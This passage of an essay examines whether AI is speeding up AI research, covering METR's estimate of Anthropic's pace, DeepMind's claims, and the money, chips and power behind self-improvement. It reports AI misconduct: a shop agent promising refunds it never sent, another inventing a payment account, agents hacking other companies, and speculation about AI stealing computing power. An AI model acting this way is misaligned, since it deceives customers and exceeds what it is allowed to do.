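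Asking people is easier but no more reliable, as the gap between 20% faster and 19% slower suggests. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it, a possibility the strict catch-22 leaves out too.

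The time saved may also not be worth much. With AI, a researcher can make twenty extra charts in the time two used to take, but this tenfold speedup doesn't advance the research if nobody needed the charts.

The same problem affects Anthropic's report that its engineers each ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, and every project needs both in fixed proportion. Even if coding took no time, they could finish only twice as many projects and would write only twice as much code. Thomas Kwa of METR and his readers discussed on LessWrong what could explain the rest of the increase. One possibility is that engineers now use code to test many more ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

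If extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, the figure implies a larger speed-up. With an elasticity of substitution of 1 between the two, eight times as much code would multiply research output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The same eightfold increase could therefore make research less than twice as fast or almost three times as fast. The speed-up could be smaller than either if much of the new code is worth little.

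### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Another approach is to measure, instead of tasks, how fast the models themselves improve. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026 for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

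The published estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
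| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the old pace was one unit a year, the main estimate puts the new pace at 1.9, an increase of 0.9. AI adds about 0.7 of those units, and everything else, including whatever AI was already contributing in the earlier period, comes to about 1.2. With the lower estimate of 1.4, AI adds about 0.3. Both estimates put a(I) well above zero. At 1.1, the bottom of the range, a(I) would be less than a tenth of the old pace and hard to distinguish from zero.

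Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that a doubled pace of AI progress understates how much AI speeds up the research itself, because progress also depends on chips and data, which AI does not directly supply. Linch compares this to Los Alamos, where physicists who thought twice as fast would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time. If half of the old progress came from extra computing power and half from research, and the computing half stayed the same, research would have to contribute three times as much as before to double the total. Diminishing returns would push the necessary speed-up higher still. The argument holds if METR's estimate is right, but it also makes that estimate harder to believe, since nobody has directly measured a threefold gain in research.

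New methods can also accelerate progress without help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which people developed. But the first reasoning models came out in 2024, so METR's earlier period already includes much of their effect. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

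A single jump can also look like a faster pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that the Mythos model was one big step and that the rate had not lastingly changed. He thinks the scores of unreleased models, which METR could include, rule this out. The result surprised people who follow the subject closely, such as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

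Readers cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed this evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, intermediate measures of research speed, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it disclosed that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from the company and that criticising redactions could affect METR's future access.

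The index also has limits. It covers well-specified tasks, the kind AI does best, and Anthropic's models score near the maximum on more and more of the benchmarks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report the same problem with METR's tests of public models, where the skills that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

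### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments, includes a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold has two conditions. First, the company must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, it must be plausible that the cause is AI automating research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

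This threshold is a matter of definition, since nothing in particular happens at a factor of two. But it gives the company a reason to estimate a(I), and the estimates approached two over several months. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and although the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description.

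METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In early November Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 9 November it wrote that it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on how fast the company's research is moving and on the models it expects to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner points out that both statements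 can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

The policy allows this because expecting a doubled rate is enough. A practical reason for that rule is that nobody can measure a rate of progress from one model, and by the time a company has enough models to measure a doubling with confidence, the doubling happened many months ago. Two is near the middle of METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so even eleven weeks of work with internal data did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the published version, thought it already had.

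Anthropic's announcement adds little to METR's estimate as evidence about the bootstrapping problem, because a forecast about future models cannot establish what current models contribute to AI research. Acting on a forecast still makes sense as a safety measure.

### Steady progress at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in October 2026 in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

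Six weeks later the head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. He was using the term loosely, to mean AI that helps researchers design, train and debug its successors. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) notes that he did not claim the process runs on its own. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, much faster than its earlier schedule.

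The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A company can release models more often without improving capability faster, by dividing the same progress among more models. AI could also be a major factor in progress that isn't accelerating. Suppose the easy ideas are running out, so the same researchers would achieve 20% less this year than last. If AI makes up the difference, the company's index rises at the same rate as before, but a fifth of the progress depends on AI. The chip industry in Thorstad's example kept a steady pace in a similar way, by increasing its research effort.

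There is no public evidence that this happened at Google DeepMind. The October finding deserves more weight than the November remark because it came from a measurement, while the remark came from an interview with an executive who had an incentive to make the company's methods sound advanced. The finding is also a reason not to treat Anthropic's acceleration as typical, since AI wrote most of the code at both companies but only Anthropic measured a clear change in pace. Anthropic may use AI better, or its index may overstate the change. Like the eightfold increase in code, the finding suggests that a laboratory can automate most of its programming and still be held back by something else.

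### Whether the gains sustain themselves

Small, well-documented cases are enough to refute the strict catch-22, the claim that AI below human level contributes nothing to better AI. AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training, Karpathy's agent found improvements that an expert had missed over several months, and Claude Sonnet 5 did useful work on the training of Claude Opus 4.8. This refutation does not depend on which laboratory is right about its pace. Anthropic's large estimates matter instead for how far the process can go.

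All of these measurements come from laboratories staffed by people, and much of AI's contribution there is making those people faster. That part would disappear if they left. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". The rate at which Claude would improve itself alone could therefore be far lower than METR's estimate of a(I), and nobody has published a measurement of that rate.

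A doubled pace is also little evidence about whether the feedback multiplier is above one. If the multiplier k is below one, feedback still increases each outside improvement to 1/(1 − k) times its original size. On METR's main estimate, the total pace is 1.9, and about 1.2 of that comes from sources other than AI's recent contribution. A multiplier of only about 0.4 would produce that ratio of roughly 1.6. In that case, Anthropic's progress would stay at its new, faster pace until people or chips raised it further.

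A loop with a multiplier above one would also produce these figures as it grew. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration within that year. But the rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues put AI's effect on research productivity below the tipping point.

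One year of faster progress could come from a loop below the threshold or one above it. Without more people or chips, a loop below the threshold would keep the same pace in the second year, while a loop above it would speed up again. Anthropic has internal forecasts and an analysis of its bottlenecks that are relevant to which to expect, but it removed both from METR's report.

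## Who supplies the money, chips and power

Even if AI does all the thinking, AI research still needs chips and electricity, and somebody has to pay for them. The resource version of the catch-22 holds only if an AI below human level contributes nothing towards its own improvement and nobody else pays for it. Neither was true by 2026, when customers were paying AI companies tens of billions of dollars a year and investors were adding more. It is less clear how much of the next model's cost customers will cover, and how quickly anyone can turn the money into chips.

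### How one model pays for the next

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to follow, because the company had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Researchers who had left OpenAI started it in 2021 with nothing to sell. Investors soon gave it hundreds of millions of dollars, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026), and it launched its first Claude model in early 2023.

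Claude then raised Anthropic's revenue from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. That growth attracted more investors, who put in $65 billion in May 2026 and more than $107 billion around the November listing. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion over the next two decades, nearly all of it on computing. Later models will run on the chips this money pays for, and revenue from those models will have to cover much of the cost.

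At the end of 2025 this loop still ran at a loss. Tully (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic then earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. Two quarters later it earned $2.08. In the funding model, an AI can pay for itself only if its income rises faster than its running costs, as Anthropic's did over those six months.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by late October and still had $131 billion of it, so getting that far had used only about $10 billion of its backers' money. He also reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement. That makes Anthropic a close counterpart, on the stock exchange, to Hanson's imaginary firm that improves its own tools.

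### What customers pay and what investors pay

OpenAI depends on investors far more than Anthropic does. The table compares the two companies in the third quarter of 2026. The OpenAI figures come from press reports collected in Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026).

| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
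| Operating costs | About $23.5 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating loss | About $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Share of costs that sales covered | 43% | 97% |

Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Anthropic includes everything customers pay through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Their losses are easier to compare, because a partner's cut that is included in revenue is also deducted as a cost.

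Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was much larger, at $104 billion. Most of it was an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares, and the shares it owed rose in value as the company did. The charge was not money spent on chips or salaries, so the operating loss is a better guide to whether the AI earns enough to cover its costs.

OpenAI expects revenue of about $35 billion in 2026 and to spend $45 billion more than it takes in. If revenue arrives as cash in the same year, customers would pay for about 44% of its spending. For 2027 it forecasts revenue of $105 billion and cash burn of $40 billion, which would raise that share to 72%. The 2027 forecast deserves some caution, because the company's expected burn for 2026 is about 80% higher than it had previously predicted.

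Some of the money also returns to the companies that invested it. In 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI paid close to half of its $34 billion in costs to Microsoft, one of its main investors. Google is buying Anthropic shares and will receive about $121 billion from Anthropic for cloud computing. These deals still produce real data centres, but a supplier's investment shows less clearly than a sale does that somebody outside the industry thinks the AI is worth the price.

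### More money than chips

Computing capacity is growing quickly, though much less quickly than Anthropic's sales. Three estimates from Epoch AI measure it in different ways:

- Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022.
- Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, looks only at the chips sold in each quarter. Their combined computing power has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023.
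- Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates how much work AI agents could do on the available chips. This grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times.

The first two figures are compatible. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, new chips soon make up most of the total, and the total then grows at the same rate. The 2.6 in Li's estimate suggests that the total has nearly reached that rate. The third figure is higher because raw speed is only part of what makes a chip good at running agents.

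Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September 2026. The world's supply of chips grew more slowly, so the company had to get a larger share of them or earn more from each, as other companies were also trying to do. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for the text AI models read and write appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to process it.

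The shortage has affected Anthropic's finances. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation, which mentions a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations and $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice. Renting at short notice costs significantly more than booking capacity years ahead. If Anthropic had paid 12% less for the short-notice computing power, it would have made a small operating profit in the third quarter.

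The funding model leaves out this delay. Anthropic had plenty of cash, but in the short run a company with more money mostly outbids other buyers for existing chips. That helps the company but adds nothing to the world's supply until manufacturers respond to the higher price.

An AI can ease the shortage by reducing the need for chips, as AlphaEvolve's changes to Google's data centres did on a small scale. The price of a given level of AI performance is also falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did, according to an Epoch AI report described by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Developers have used much of the saving to build and run more capable models, so their spending has kept rising.

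### AI shopkeepers

All this income belongs to companies. Anthropic had 5,300 employees in September 2026, and people there found customers, signed contracts and decided what to research. A model without a company would have to make money on its own, and researchers have tested this with very small businesses.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a paper from the AI safety company Andon Labs, tests how well AI models run a simulated vending machine business. The model starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email and sets prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But every model failed in some runs, often because it misread a delivery date and never recovered. In one run, Claude decided to close the business, saw that it was still being charged the daily fee, and tried to report this to the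 FBI as a cybercrime.

The second version of the test covers a simulated year. Gemini 3 Pro, tested in late 2025, finished with about $5,500, and Claude Opus 4.6, tested a few months later, finished with about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000. It also found that Opus 4.6 had raised its profits partly by promising refunds it never sent.

Real customers were harder to handle than simulated ones. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025, while people stocked the shelves. The shop lost money. Employees talked Claude into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also told customers to send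 payments to an account it had made up.

The second phase, later in 2025, used newer Claude models and gave them better records and a procedure for checking costs before quoting a price. The shop expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. A second AI, acting as chief executive, was less useful because it approved most of the requests for lenient treatment that it was supposed to control. The shopkeeper was still easy to fool. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tried hard to trick a similar machine, which gave away most of its stock, including a games console, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

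Much of the improvement at Anthropic came from ordinary business procedures, which people had to design. The models in these trials were also well out of date by late 2026, so the losses are poor evidence about what the newest models could earn.

A vending machine is too small a business to pay for AI research. The best simulated result was a profit of about $7,500 a year. Chen and colleagues used agents for alignment research that cost $4 an hour each, or about $35,000 a year for one running nonstop. A model could earn far more by writing software, as Claude already does for Anthropic's customers. For a model on its own, finding clients, winning their trust and collecting payment would be harder than writing the software.

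### What an agent can buy

By late 2026, subscribers could connect an agent to their accounts and let it browse the web, send email and make purchases. An agent with a payment card could also rent a few chips by the hour from a cloud company's website and use them to train a small model. It would then be carrying out the whole loop on a small scale, but with its user's money.

The user could also cancel the card. An AI cannot own a company or sign a contract in its own name, so a person or firm has to be responsible for anything it buys. This hardly matters for a few hours of computing, but the supplier of a data centre wants to know who will still be paying in ten years.

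An AI might steal computing power instead. According to NPR, it emerged in the summer of 2026 that agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers had hacked other companies. This makes the old scenario of an AI that spreads across the internet more credible than when Kruel dismissed it. But training a leading model takes many thousands of chips for months, and using them unnoticed for that long is much harder than breaking in. An AI could more plausibly steal computing power to run extra copies of itself, which needs fewer machines and can stop and start.

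### Factories, power and permits

A data centre can go up quickly if everything it needs already exists. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in an empty factory in Memphis in 122 days. The chips came from plants that had taken years to build. The local grid could not supply enough power at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. The county did not issue a permit for 15 of them until July 2025.

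Chip factories take years to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began large-scale production there in late 2024. The factory depends on machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. Only ASML, a Dutch company, can make these machines, and it relies on specialised suppliers for their lasers and mirrors. A shortage at any of these firms can delay the others, and extra money may take years to increase the supply of chips.

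New power plants are also slow to come online. Rand and colleagues (2024), at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, found in *Queued Up* that a typical American power project completed in 2023 took nearly five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating. AI might shorten part of this wait by preparing applications or designing equipment faster. It can do much less about lawsuits from neighbours or years-long backlogs at turbine factories.

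Politics also affects the supply. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. American export controls are one reason for the gap. Even with enough money and talent, a Chinese laboratory may therefore be unable to buy the chips it wants. Its position is much closer to Kruel's picture than Anthropic's is.

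Kruel was right that an AI would need a whole technological civilisation to make its hardware, but many of the people and companies in that civilisation have chosen to help. The suppliers know they are helping to build AI, and several, including Google and Microsoft, build competing models. Dependence on so many people has slowed AI development less than Kruel expected, though they could still stop helping.

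### If investors stopped paying

OpenAI was already having trouble raising money in late 2026. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company set out to raise $30 billion in September, then cut its target to $20 billion, and still had not closed the round by December. OpenAI also has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. The mood was poor across the industry, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by more than 11% between early October and Anthropic's listing.

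OpenAI forecasts that it will spend about $145 billion in 2027 and take in $105 billion. If it ran out of cash and got no new investment, it would have to cut spending by 28% to match its revenue. If revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, the cut would be 52%. The company would probably protect the models that bring in money and cut research on their successors. It would resemble the AI in the funding model whose income covers its running costs but leaves nothing for improvement.

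Anthropic is closer to covering its costs but has less freedom to cut spending. Tully calculates that it cannot cancel about $441 billion, or 70%, of its $630 billion in computing contracts. Its total commitments of $895 billion would average about $45 billion a year over 20 years. Revenue at the third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year would cover that, but the payments may not be spread evenly and the company has other costs. A fall in sales could therefore push it further below break-even even if its models kept improving.

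Trouble at one company might not stop the others. Google can fund AI research from its advertising business, and in June 2026 it also planned to raise $80 billion for AI, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports. A general loss of confidence would be more serious. In Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026), market analyst Kelvin Wong warned that a sustained fall in Anthropic's shares could lead investors to revalue AI companies in general. The circular deals between AI companies and their suppliers would help losses spread.

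Even a general crash would leave the existing models and data centres in place. Other buyers would take over bankrupt companies' chips, probably at a low price, and researchers could keep using them. The benefit would fade as the chips aged, since a leading chip falls far behind newer ones within a few years. If nobody paid for replacements, AI would improve mainly through better software.

In the late 1980s the market for expert systems collapsed, and companies and governments cut their spending on AI for years. Expert systems had not earned enough to pay for their successors, and few outsiders would make up the difference. A few researchers kept working on neural networks with little money and slow computers. Their approach succeeded in 2012 with AlexNet, which was trained on two graphics cards that Nvidia had developed for video games.
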